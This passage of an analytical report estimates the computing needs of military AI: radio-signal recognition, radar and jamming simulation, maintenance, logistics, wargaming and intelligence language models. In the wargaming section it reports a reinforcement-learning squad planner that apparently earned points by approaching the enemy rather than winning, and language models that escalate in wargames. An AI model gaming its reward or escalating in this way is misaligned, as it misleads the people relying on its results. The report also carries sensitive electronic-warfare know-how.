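- decisions at 37.5 million samples a second: 37.5 million / 900 ≈ 41,700 a second
- total: 364,000 × 41,700 ≈ 1.5×10^10 FLOP/s

That is 1/65,000 of an H100's peak 16-bit performance and 1/60 of the computing a small drone needs for lock-on. The chip uses about 1.2 watts, so electrical power is rarely the obstacle.

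Many military receivers cover a much wider band, and larger networks raise the requirement quickly:

| Network | FLOP per decision | FLOP/s at 37.5 million samples/s | FLOP/s at 1 billion samples/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltani and colleagues | 3.6×10^5 | 1.5×10^10 | 4×10^11 |
| *A Lightweight Deep Learning Model* | 2.4×10^6 | 7×10^11 | 1.8×10^13 |
| *Radio-FM*, smallest | 9.8×10^8 | 3.6×10^13 | 10^15 |
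| *Radio-FM*, largest | 5.3×10^10 | 1.9×10^15 | 5×10^16 |

The largest model would need about 128 H100s at 40% utilization to process a billion samples a second, and no fighter can carry that many. Listening stations on the ground could house them, but a hundred stations would need 12,800. However, a radar is silent between pulses, so a simple detector can discard most of the recording before the model processes it. If 1% remains, 128 H100s are enough for all hundred stations.

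Engineers continue to build for small chips, and a shortage of H100s would not delay this kind of work. *A Heterogeneous Neural Network Accelerator for End-to-End Multitask RF Signal Recognition* (2026) describes a design that splits the work between an FPGA and an ordinary low-power processor and is meant to return a result in under 100 microseconds. In *Can You Fix My Neural Network?* (2021), a policy trained by reinforcement learning adjusts a radio's own signal so that receivers can still recognize it. The policy runs in 41 microseconds and uses less than 1% of an FPGA.

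### Simulating radar echoes

Jammer designers also need to know how aircraft and ships look to a radar. A target's radar cross-section measures how strongly it reflects the radar's signal back, and it can change enormously as an aircraft turns. A jammer has to overpower the real echo to hide an aircraft, or imitate an echo convincingly to create a false target. Engineers can measure their own aircraft, but they usually have to simulate the enemy's.

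The most exact methods divide the target's surface into small triangles and solve for the electric currents on all of them at once. The triangles must be much smaller than the radar's wavelength, so doubling the frequency quadruples the number of unknowns. In *Fast Angular Sweep Monostatic Radar Cross Section Computation via Model Order Reduction* (2026), an F-16 at 500 megahertz has 125,721 unknowns, and the standard method took 30 minutes to calculate its echo from 50 directions. At 10 gigahertz, a typical frequency for a fighter's radar, the same aircraft would have about 50 million unknowns.

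AI can speed up these calculations. In *Accelerating wave-scattering simulations with learned search directions*, Sun, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to suggest where the solver should look for a solution. The solver still checks every step against the exact equations. The group, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tested it on a simulated quadcopter with 1.04 million unknowns. Calculating the echo from 361 directions took 16 hours on A100s, compared with 21 days for the fastest conventional solver. The results differed from a more exact solution by a median of 1.24 decibels, or about a third in signal strength. That is close to the difference between two independent measurements of a standard test object.

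Training the network took 845 GPU-hours on A100s and A800s. At 40% utilization, that is 3.8×10^20 FLOP, or 11 H100-days. Grok 4's training run used 1.3 million times as much computing. Using the network for one or two such calculations would save as much computing as its training used.

Comparing the simulation with AI training in FLOP can mislead, because the two often use different numerical precision. Physics codes often store each number in 64 bits (double precision) because small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Sun's group computed its equations in 64 bits but trained the network mostly in 16 bits. An H100 reaches about 67 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. H100-equivalents, which Epoch bases on 8-bit speed, are therefore a poor guide to how much physics a country can simulate. Ordinary scientific supercomputers can also run these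 simulations.

At high frequencies, engineers can avoid most of this computation by treating radar waves as rays that bounce off the surface like light. In *BVH-Accelerated Ray Tracing for High-Frequency Electromagnetic Backscattering* (2026), Pasquale, Hu and colleagues simulated an Airbus A380 at 10 gigahertz from 125,000 directions, which took about 27 minutes on 32 AMD MI250X GPUs, or 14.4 GPU-hours. A 155-meter destroyer would need roughly three times as many rays. In 32-bit arithmetic the error grew to only 2–3% after 100 reflections, which is usually acceptable, so this method depends less on double precision.

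If an H100 is as fast as an MI250X at this, the sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested for electromagnetic and infrared modelling could do nearly 10,000 such scans a year. However, the code treats the aircraft as bare metal and ignores how waves bend around edges. Both simplifications matter most for stealth aircraft, which have absorbing coatings and shapes that suppress ordinary reflections. Engineers still need the slower methods for at least part of the work on these aircraft.

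### Training countermeasures

Reinforcement learning can search for countermeasures by playing a simulated jammer against a simulated radar. The jammer's policy chooses a frequency and a technique, observes the radar's response, and receives a reward when the radar loses its target. Researchers also use reinforcement learning for the radar's side. In *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a network to choose sites for radars where jamming would affect them less. Two of the researchers work at China Electronics Technology Group.

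The simulator can look up echoes that engineers calculated beforehand instead of solving the scattering equations for every pulse. If one policy trains on a billion pulses and each takes a billion FLOP to simulate, the simulation takes 10^18 FLOP in total. The table assumes this figure, a library of simulated echoes, and that developing the AI models takes 20 times as much compute as the final training run.

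| Work in a year | Assumptions | GPUs in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| Radio foundation models | 3.2×10^19 FLOP × 10 models × 4 runs × 20 | 2 |
| Small recognizers | 2.9×10^18 FLOP × 100 models × 52 runs × 20 | 24 |
| Countermeasure policies | 10^18 FLOP × 1,000 radar modes × 4 runs × 20 | 6 |
| Ray-traced scans | 20,000 × 14.4 GPU-hours | 33 |
| Exact simulations | 1,000 × 21 days × 2 GPUs | 115 |

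The first three rows are in H100s at 40% utilization, and the last two are in the older chips the researchers used. The total is 180 GPUs, about a ten-thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Physics accounts for four fifths of the total. The last row would fall from 115 GPUs to about four with the solver from Sun's group.

The number of policies is a guess, and a much more detailed simulator could easily make the third row a hundred times larger, but that would still take only 600 H100s. As in simulated air combat, the harder problem is knowing how the enemy's equipment behaves. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) criticizes some earlier work for assuming unrealistic knowledge of the jammer.

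### Recordings of enemy signals

Telling individual transmitters apart shows most clearly how much recordings matter. Zhou's group fine-tuned its largest model with different numbers of labelled examples:

| Labelled examples per transmitter | 150 WiFi transmitters | 100 aircraft transponders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.8% | 24.1% |
| 100 | 52.0% | 92.3% |
| Full training set | 91.6% | 99.4% |

With 100 examples per transmitter, going from the 17-million-parameter model to the largest one raised accuracy on the WiFi transmitters from 46.9% to 52.0%, but took almost seven times as much computing per signal. Ten times as many recordings had raised accuracy by 40 points. The real need for recordings may be greater, because the model had already been trained on unlabelled signals from the same WiFi collection, and an armed force can't count on having such signals from an enemy's radars.

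Simulation can supply some of the missing recordings. Radios and radars generate signals by fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can produce realistic copies. In O'Shea's 2017 experiment, the best network trained on simulated signals was 94% accurate on other simulated signals and 87% accurate on real transmissions between two radios almost side by side. Fine-tuning on real recordings recovered much of the lost accuracy.

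But an armed force may not know the rules. Militaries keep some radar modes for wartime and avoid using them where others can listen, so the most important signals may be missing from every archive. A simulator can't reproduce a waveform unless someone has intercepted it or stolen its design. The recordings that do exist are rarely public. *EMind* (2025), another foundation model for radio signals, uses a proprietary dataset collected to identify transmitters on ships. Aircraft, ships and satellites have to intercept the signals that are still missing, and experts then have to label them.

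Once a war starts, the enemy has to switch on its hidden modes, and a force is then limited by how fast it can learn from them. Haigh (2026), a specialist in AI for electronic warfare, argues that such systems should keep learning after they enter service. This can take little computing. Training the 26,638-parameter network with ten passes through 10,000 new recordings takes about 7×10^11 FLOP, which a chip delivering a trillion FLOP/s could do in under a second. Collecting and labelling the recordings would take far longer.

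## Logistics, maintenance and war planning

Armed forces also use AI to keep equipment running, move supplies and decide how to fight. These jobs have very different computing needs, though people often group them together as "decision support". A laptop can predict which helicopter gearboxes are likely to fail, and ordinary servers can schedule cargo flights. But searching for the best way to fight a war by simulating it many times could use as many chips as a frontier lab has.

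### Predicting failures

Crews usually replace a part when it breaks or after a fixed number of hours or miles. With predictive maintenance, they replace it when data suggest that it will soon fail. This doesn't always require AI, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. A simple statistical model can use past repairs to estimate how the risk of failure rises with a part's age and use.

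Fitting such a model takes almost no computing. With 100 parameters, 10 million repair records and 1,000 passes through the data, the training formula gives

6 × 100 × 10 million × 1,000 = 6×10^12 FLOP

A laptop that does 10 billion useful operations a second would finish in ten minutes.

Sensors produce far more data than repair records do. Navy officials told GAO that they had increased some sensor readings from once an hour to once a second, or 3,600 times as many. For a large air force, one might assume:

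- flight time: 5,000 aircraft × 500 hours a year = 9 billion seconds
- readings: 1,000 sensors, each read once a second = 9 trillion a year, or 36 terabytes at four bytes each
- one training run: 6 × 1 million parameters × 9 billion seconds × 10 passes = 5.4×10^17 FLOP
- a year's work: 100 models × 12 runs × 20 for experiments × 5.4×10^17 = 1.3×10^22 FLOP

Here the model processes all the readings from one second as a single token. One H100 at 40% utilization could do the year's work, and Grok 4's training run used nearly 40,000 times as much computing.

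The US Air Force's main system for this is PANDA, which it developed with C3 AI. PANDA analyzes sensor data and maintenance histories for signs of coming failures. It has spread to 16 types of aircraft and routinely generates over 30,000 recommendations and alerts, according to the Air Force's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*. Airforce Technology reports that the Air Force raised the contract's ceiling to $450 million through October 2029. Most of the money presumably goes to software and engineers, since a few H100s would cover the computing even if the estimate above were several times too low.

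Official audits found other obstacles. The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. DefenseScoop's *Watchdog* reported that twenty years later, the inspector general found that the Pentagon had not fully implemented it on any weapon system. The DOD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) recommended, among other things, setting up a way to report which projects and tools existed.

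Army units told GAO that they lacked portable notebook computers for copying data off vehicles and aircraft. Some aircraft stored sensor data on obsolete memory cards, and Navy ships had too little bandwidth to send all their readings ashore. Army pilots also often rounded up their flight hours to meet training requirements, so the logbooks overstated how much the aircraft had flown.

Bad predictions then made crews distrust the system. In the Navy's first shipboard trial, the crew didn't act on the warnings, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. Crew members acted more often in a second trial, after the Navy had corrected the algorithms and coached the crew. The Army credited predictive maintenance with avoiding $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years. But the services generally had no measures to separate its effect from that of other changes, so GAO couldn't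 establish how well it worked.

### Spare parts, routes and schedules

Predicting that a part will fail doesn't help much if there is no spare. The Air Force chose certain components of its KC-135 tanker aircraft for predictive maintenance because it had enough spares, but three years later it had run out of them. Forecasting demand for parts takes about as little computing as fitting the repair model. If a military stocks five million kinds of part, ten years of monthly demand figures come to 600 million numbers, which fit in a laptop's memory.

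Deciding where to store the parts and which aircraft should carry them is an optimization problem. A planner writes the costs and limits as equations. Many of the unknowns are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a certain aircraft flies a certain route. The software, called a solver, first allows fractions, such as half an aircraft, because that version is quick to solve. It then fixes one decision at a time to yes or no, and drops any set of choices that can't lead to a better plan than the best complete one found so far.

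More chips help little with problems such as routing trucks. A truck can visit 20 depots in 2.4×10^18 different orders, and each extra depot multiplies that number. With a thousand times as much computing, a program that could check every order for 20 depots could handle only 22. Good algorithms skip nearly all of these checks.

In 1991, the US military used a DARPA-funded program called DART to plan transport for the Gulf War. DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, and took hours to produce plans that had previously taken weeks, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A workstation of that period did perhaps ten million FLOP/s. At that speed, ten hours of computing comes to 3.6×10^11 FLOP, which the laptop in the earlier example would do in 36 seconds.

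A modern force can attempt much larger problems. If it ran 100 servers for eight hours every night, each doing 10^11 useful operations a second, it would do about 3×10^17 operations a night, as many as one H100 does in 12 minutes at 40% utilization. An H100 couldn't simply take over the job, because GPUs are fast when thousands of calculations follow the same steps, and a solver jumps between branches of different sizes. Some newer solvers do use GPUs, mainly for very large problems with few or no yes-or-no decisions.

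Supply rules and poor stock data also hold back this work. Military units generally have to hand in a broken part before they get a replacement, so the Air Force and Navy had to arrange exceptions for parts predicted from sensor data to fail soon. Officials told GAO that they still needed to improve their data on parts, and a solver that works from a wrong stock count can send an aircraft to collect parts that aren't there.

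Scheduling software is also moving into combat. *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (Terrill, 2026) describes a tool from the American start-up Smack Technologies that is meant to help commanders choose targets and decide the order and timing of strikes. The best sequence depends on how the enemy reacts to each strike, so finding it requires simulating both sides.

### What game-playing systems took to train

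Developers can also use reinforcement learning for war planning, by having a program play a simulated war against itself millions of times. The best-documented large efforts of this kind come from video games, and they are now history. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight over a map they can only partly see. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put its training at 770 petaFLOP/s-days, a unit that means 10^15 FLOP/s kept up for a day:

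770 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.7×10^22 FLOP

Grok 4's training run used about 7,500 times as much. The OpenAI figure covers only the GPUs that adjusted the model, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. The GPUs that chose the moves and the ordinary processors that ran the games each accounted for about another 30%. If all the money had been spent on GPUs adjusting the model, the total would have been about 2.2×10^23 FLOP.

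Berner and colleagues then trained a second agent from scratch, using the final code and game rules. It took 150 petaFLOP/s-days, about a fifth as much compute as the first agent, and won over 98% of its games against that agent. Frontier models also take much less compute to train with a known method than to develop in the first place.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a similar amount of computing. DeepMind trained a league of 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 TPUs, Google's AI chips. At 40% of each chip's peak of 123 trillion FLOP/s, this comes to 7×10^22 FLOP if "32 TPUs" means single chips, and 2.9×10^23 if it means boards of four. Berner's group cited AlphaStar among the projects of the time that had matched or slightly exceeded its own scale.

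### Why a war costs more to simulate than a game

OpenAI Five has 159 million parameters and runs one copy for each of its five players. At 6 FLOP per parameter, each step of the game took about 5 × 6 × 159 million, or 4.8×10^9, FLOP in training. Dividing the total training compute by this gives 14 trillion steps, or nearly 60,000 years of play.

A campaign simulator must track fuel, weather, radar, missiles and damage for thousands of units over weeks, whereas the air combat simulators described earlier cover a few aircraft for minutes. If one step took ten seconds on one processor core, 14 trillion steps would keep 4.4 million cores busy for a year. But a campaign planner could make decisions less often. A 30-day campaign with hourly decisions has 720 steps, compared with about 20,000 in a Dota game. Playing as many campaigns as OpenAI Five played games would then take 160,000 cores for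 a year, or about 1,250 servers with 128 cores each. Such a project would need mostly ordinary processors, which are much easier to buy than advanced AI chips.

Reusing the same simulated games doesn't save much. Berner's group found that training on each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the agent from becoming competent. The group expected its method to work in any two-sided contest that developers could simulate "in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances", but few military simulators can run at close to that scale.

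### Learned commanders

Published military work is tiny by comparison. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025), by Black of the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and Darken of the Naval Postgraduate School, describes an AI commander trained for a simple combat game on a board of 10 by 10 hexagons. The commander sends each group of three units to one of 49 areas, and fixed rules control how the units move and fight. This combination averaged 490 points against an opponent controlled entirely by fixed rules. A player using the same rules as the opponent averaged about zero, and a network that controlled every unit directly averaged −603.

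The test used the same opponent as the training, so a human who noticed the commander's habits might do much better. The commander's scores were still rising when training stopped after ten million steps, so more computing would probably have improved it. The published layer sizes suggest that each training example took about 28 million FLOP. With 16 examples per step, the whole run took about 4.5×10^15 FLOP, or 11 seconds on an H100.

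*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a planner that the US Army Cyber Institute is developing for small units. It trains on a gaming PC that costs $4,000 to $5,000, because a squad leader may have only a few hours to plan and no connection to a data center. In the test, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a simulated village. After 3.8 hours of training at 50 times normal speed, the friendly squad had not destroyed the enemy.

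| System | Training FLOP | Time on one H100 at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Darken's commander | 4.5×10^15 | 11 seconds |
| Corbett's squad planner | at most 1.2×10^18 | 50 minutes |
| OpenAI Five, second agent | 1.3×10^22 | 1 year |
| OpenAI Five | 6.7×10^22 | 5 years |
| AlphaStar | 0.7–2.9×10^23 | 6–23 years |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 40,000 years |

### What extra training can't fix

OpenAI Five trained in the same software that Dota players compete in, so tactics that worked in training also worked against the champions. A war simulator only approximates a war, so a program that trains in it for longer gets better at the simulated war, including the parts the simulator gets wrong.

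Corbett's planner shows how this can happen even in a small exercise. It earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, or 9.5 in total for a squad of ten. But it also earned 0.002 points for every decision that brought it closer to the enemy, up to 10 points over the 5,000 decisions allowed. The version with the highest average score, 8.66, killed nobody and lost nobody, so it probably earned its points by moving toward the enemy. Corbett blames the failure on the program settling too early on a mediocre solution, and suggests starting the search from the squad leader's own plan. If the scoring was at fault, more computing would only have made the squad better at approaching the enemy.

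The simulator also did not let soldiers take cover inside buildings or call in artillery, so training in it for longer would not teach a squad to defend a house.

The same problem affects planners who only want to know how often a plan succeeds. If a plan wins about half the time, 10,000 simulated campaigns give its success rate to within about one percentage point, and a million give it to within a tenth of a point. But if the simulator exaggerates a missile's range, both estimates could be ten points too high. Extra computing is better spent on varying the assumptions. Planners could test a plan against a thousand versions of the enemy, with different missile ranges, stockpiles and tactics, and look for a plan that does tolerably well against most of them. This can require up to a thousand times as much computing, and it protects only against errors in the assumptions that planners thought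 to vary.

### Language models as players

Language models offer another way to represent people. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the US Air Force asked companies for wargames in which AI agents play "every entity" and respond to events on their own. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that nobody really knows how to include the fog of war, the confusion and missing information of real combat. Niewood hopes that AI versions of individual commanders might help, and plans to use AI on both sides.

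The computing for this adds up quickly. Suppose a language model of Marin's size, at 46 billion FLOP per token, plays 100 commanders for 100 turns, and each commander uses 10,000 tokens per turn:

100 × 100 × 10,000 × 46 billion = 4.6×10^18 FLOP per campaign

At 10% utilization, one H100 needs about 13 hours to play this campaign once. Playing 10,000 such campaigns in a 12-hour night would take nearly 11,000 H100s. If the model played 10,000 entities instead of 100, as a literal reading of the Air Force's request might require, the same number of campaigns would take about 1.1 million H100s, more than 60% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The Air Force could greatly reduce this number by using a language model only for the commanders and simple rules for trucks and radar stations.

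However, playing more games would not make the players more realistic. In *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming program, discusses why AI models tend to escalate in open-ended games. If a model uses missiles sooner than real Chinese or American commanders would, running 10,000 campaigns will only repeat that error. Niewood also warned that adversaries may think differently from Americans. Planners have little evidence to check a simulated Chinese commander against, since China hasn't fought a major war in recent decades.

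Interest in AI for wargaming is growing nonetheless. The newsletter Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (2026) listed a tournament between American service members and AI, and the Naval War College's conference on AI in wargaming. It also listed an AI that, by planning during play, beat leading war-game programs after fewer practice games than they had needed. Such methods could reduce training compute, but they use more computing in each game.

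War planning could use as many chips as a frontier lab, but maintenance and routing could not. There is no public evidence that any armed force uses that much computing for war planning, although a classified program could be much larger than the published ones. Black and Darken describe limited computing power as a typical problem for reinforcement learning in combat simulations, and they designed their AI commander to work within that limit.

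## Processing intelligence with language models

A language model that can play a commander in a wargame can also read what real commanders write. Intelligence services collect far more calls and messages than their linguists can translate, and they keep archives of old reports that nobody has time to reread. Language models can help with several parts of this work:

- turning recorded speech into text and translating it
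- sorting messages by subject and urgency, and summarizing the important ones
- linking facts across sources, such as two reports that mention the same phone number
- drafting plans, orders and briefings
- writing code for the databases and tools that analysts use

The computing each job takes depends mainly on how much the model has to read and write. To sort a message, the model reads the text and writes one label. To translate it, the model writes about as much as it reads. Linking facts usually starts with a search, in which software finds the documents closest in meaning to an analyst's question. The model may then read 100,000 tokens of these documents to write one paragraph. Plans and code involve the most writing, because recent models work through a hard problem in text, called reasoning, before they answer.

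An armed force can get its own model by running an open-weight model unchanged, fine-tuning one, or training a new one from scratch.

### Running an open-weight model

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The chips still have to hold all 671 billion in memory, because the next token may need a different 37 billion. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than a standard server with eight H100s can hold. Two such servers would cost about $800,000 at $50,000 per chip, which is low enough for PLA units to ask for DeepSeek-based systems in their tenders.

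Two servers are enough for a small staff, but reading intercepts in bulk takes more. Suppose a service collects a billion messages a day, each 100 tokens long, and a model with 37 billion active parameters reads them all:

1 billion × 100 × 2 × 37 billion = 7.4×10^21 FLOP a day

One H100 delivers 3.5×10^19 FLOP a day at 40% utilization, so the job needs about 210 H100s. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each message, it produces ten times as many tokens as it reads. Writing uses the chips less efficiently than reading, and at 10% utilization it takes another 8,600 H100s.

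The table gives the total for several versions of the job, with reading at 40% utilization and writing at 10%.

| Work on a billion messages a day | H100s |
|---|---|
| A small model (1 billion parameters) labels every message | 6 |
| The 37-billion model reads every message | 210 |
| It also translates each one, writing 100 tokens | 1,070 |
| It instead writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each one | 8,800 |
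| The small model labels everything, and the large one reasons about 1% | 94 |

Even 8,800 H100s would cost only about $440 million, and they equal half a percent of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The option in the last row is nearly a hundred times cheaper but, as with satellite images, anything the small model discards is lost. If a smuggler writes that the cake is ready, a small model will probably classify the message as being about baking and discard it.

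False alarms are a good reason to use more computing on each message. Suppose 10,000 of the billion messages matter, and the model wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Analysts would then get about 10 million false alarms a day, or a thousand for every message that matters. A large model could recheck the flagged messages more slowly and remove many of the false alarms, using fewer than 100 H100s.

Transcribing ten million hours of phone calls a day would take at most about 100 H100s at 40% utilization. A speech recognizer the size of OpenAI's open-weight Whisper needs somewhat under 10^11 FLOP for each second of sound, so the daily total would be at most 3.6×10^21 FLOP.

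Answering analysts' questions takes more computing. If 50,000 analysts each ask 50 questions a day, and the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for each question, the work takes about 580 H100s, nearly all for reading. An agency would need perhaps three times as many because most analysts work in the daytime.

### Why writing takes more chips than reading

A model can read all 100 tokens of a message at once because it already has them, so the chip can apply each parameter it fetches from memory to many tokens. When writing, the model has to finish each token before starting the next, because each depends on the ones before it. The chip therefore has to fetch the active parameters again for every new token.

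An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. At 8 bits each, 37 billion parameters take up 37 gigabytes, so the chip can read them all about 90 times a second, generating one token each time. At 74 billion FLOP per token, that takes 6.7×10^12 FLOP/s, which is less than 1% of the chip's 16-bit peak. The arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time because memory can't supply data fast enough.

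The usual remedy is to answer many messages at once, so that each parameter fetched serves all of them. With 15 messages at a time, the chip would reach 10% of its peak. A mixture of experts like DeepSeek-V3 needs about 18 times as many, or 270, because different tokens use different parts of the network. Each answer also needs its own working memory, which grows with the length of the text, and the chip can't take on more messages once its memory is full.

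The 10% utilization for writing is therefore a guess, and the real figure depends on the job. A service that sorts yesterday's messages overnight can process them in large groups, because nobody is waiting, and might reach considerably higher utilization. Grouping is harder when an officer wants an answer within seconds. Doubling the utilization for writing to 20% would cut the 8,800 H100s to about 4,500.

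Commercial prices roughly support the estimate here that writing a token takes four times as much computing as reading one. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the price of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, a ratio of about three to one. The comparison is only approximate because prices also reflect competition and profit.

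Because memory speed matters, a chip that is poor for training can be good for generating text. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under American export rules. It has about 15% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed but reads its memory nearly 20% faster, so it could roughly match an H100 at generating tokens. Measuring the supply of chips by arithmetic speed can also understate its growth. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity for running agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by 8-bit speed had grown 2.6-fold.

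### Fine-tuning one

A general model may handle formal Arabic or Chinese well and still fail on slang, military abbreviations or a regional dialect. Fine-tuning on examples can fix much of this cheaply. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on a billion tokens takes

6 × 37 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.2×10^20 FLOP

or about six H100-days at 40% utilization.

Memory is again the larger obstacle. Adjusting every parameter typically requires about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including space for the latest correction and a running average of earlier corrections. For 671 billion parameters, that is nearly 11 trillion bytes, which fills 134 H100s. Those chips would finish the billion tokens in little more than an hour. A force without 134 connected chips can instead leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of added ones, which requires only a few servers.

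Good training examples are harder to get than chips. A linguist who translates 2,500 words a day would need about 1,250 years to produce a billion tokens. In practice, a service would fine-tune on a much smaller set of translations and a larger amount of untranslated text.

The Pentagon plans to do this kind of work in its own data centers. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told Congress in May 2026 about a program called AI Arsenal, with regional centers of 10 megawatts or more that would, among other things, fine-tune models to understand local dialects in intercepts from the Middle East (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). OpenAI had about 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt center would hold about 9,200 H100-equivalents, enough to fine-tune a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on 150 billion tokens in under three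 hours. Most of the center's capacity would presumably go to running models.

### Training one from scratch: Israel's Unit 8200

The best-documented attempt by an intelligence service to build its own language model is by Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. The Guardian reported it on March 6, 2025, in Davies and Abraham (2025), *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. Its partner in the investigation, +972 Magazine, published a parallel account, *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the unit was building the model. One source said the unit had trained it on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly by intercepting Palestinians' conversations. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024.

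Unit 8200 first tried to use a commercial model. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access or let it install a model on its offline network, though the army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft. The models available at the time also understood only formal Arabic. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, the officer who led the project, said in a 2024 lecture that the army needed a model for the spoken dialects.

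How much computing would this take? Arabic usually takes more tokens per word than English, so 100 billion words might come to 150 billion tokens. If the model has 70 billion parameters, which is only an assumption, the run takes

6 × 70 billion × 150 billion ≈ 6×10^22 FLOP

That is about an 8,000th of the computing used to train Grok 4. A hundred H100s could do that much in 18 days. If development took 20 times as much computing as the final run, the same chips would need a year. They would cost $5 million.

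The two assumptions don't fit together well, however. According to a rule of thumb from 2022, a developer with a fixed amount of computing gets the best model by using about 20 tokens for each parameter, but this run uses only two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a 2025 finding that recent models use 20 times more data than the rule suggests. Developers accept the longer training because it produces a small model good for its size and cheap to run. The next table shows what other assumptions would imply.

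| Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Grok 4's run is larger by | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 billion | 150 billion | 6.8×10^21 | 74,000 times | 2 |
| 70 billion | 150 billion | 6.3×10^22 | 8,000 times | 18 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9×10^23 | 850 times | 170 |
| 70 billion | 28 trillion | 1.2×10^25 | 43 times | 3,400 |

A unit with only 150 billion tokens of text would probably choose a model of about the size in the first row. To get a larger one, it could add text from the internet or continue training an existing open-weight model. If it continued training an existing model, the calculation for 70 billion parameters would still hold, but it would cover only the training done by the unit itself.

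The unit seems to have been held back more by a lack of experts and suitable text than by a lack of computing power. Progress came after October 2023, when employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft joined the unit as reservists and brought knowledge that few companies had. The internet has little spoken Arabic, so even a phone call asking someone to come outside was valuable for training. An army without Israel's access to a population's phones could not easily collect as much.

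Smaller language models were already in use and can do a lot with little computing. They transcribe calls, translate spoken Arabic into Hebrew and sort the results. +972 Magazine reports that this lets commanders in the West Bank pick people to arrest without knowing Arabic or waiting for Unit 8200's linguists. Intelligence sources said arrests had risen significantly as a result. They worried less about the models' accuracy than about how many people the army could now arrest on vague suspicion.

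A much more ambitious version of this approach would need hardware like a frontier lab's. The national centers in Stanley's plan would each have at least 100 megawatts of power for training the largest models on classified data. By OpenAI's ratio, 100 megawatts corresponds to about 92,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month or one as large as Grok 4's in just over five months.

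### Renting a model: the Pentagon's use

The United States has so far paid companies for access to their closed models instead. In May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. The companies pay for the training, and the Pentagon gets models at or near the frontier.

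The drawback is that the supplier or its government can end the arrangement. When Anthropic insisted on limiting the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and switched to its competitors. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September, including all work on Maven Smart System. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called relying on a single model a mistake.

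Other countries are more exposed to losing access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that allied governments lost access without warning, and recommends open-weight models as one form of insurance.

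The Pentagon's use of generative AI grew very quickly in 2026. About 80,000 people in the department had used it by the start of 2025. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI platform, with Google's Gemini, and it added ChatGPT and Grok the following August. GenAI.mil had passed 1.2 million users by mid-May 2026, according to Stanley's testimony, and the Pentagon counted over 1.6 million in the platform's first six months.

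In September, GenAI.mil had a total of 1.7 million users out of about 3 million personnel, and roughly half a million of those users used it almost every day, according to Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. This is hard to reconcile with a headline from the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). One of the officials may have been counting visits, or counting people with several accounts more than once.

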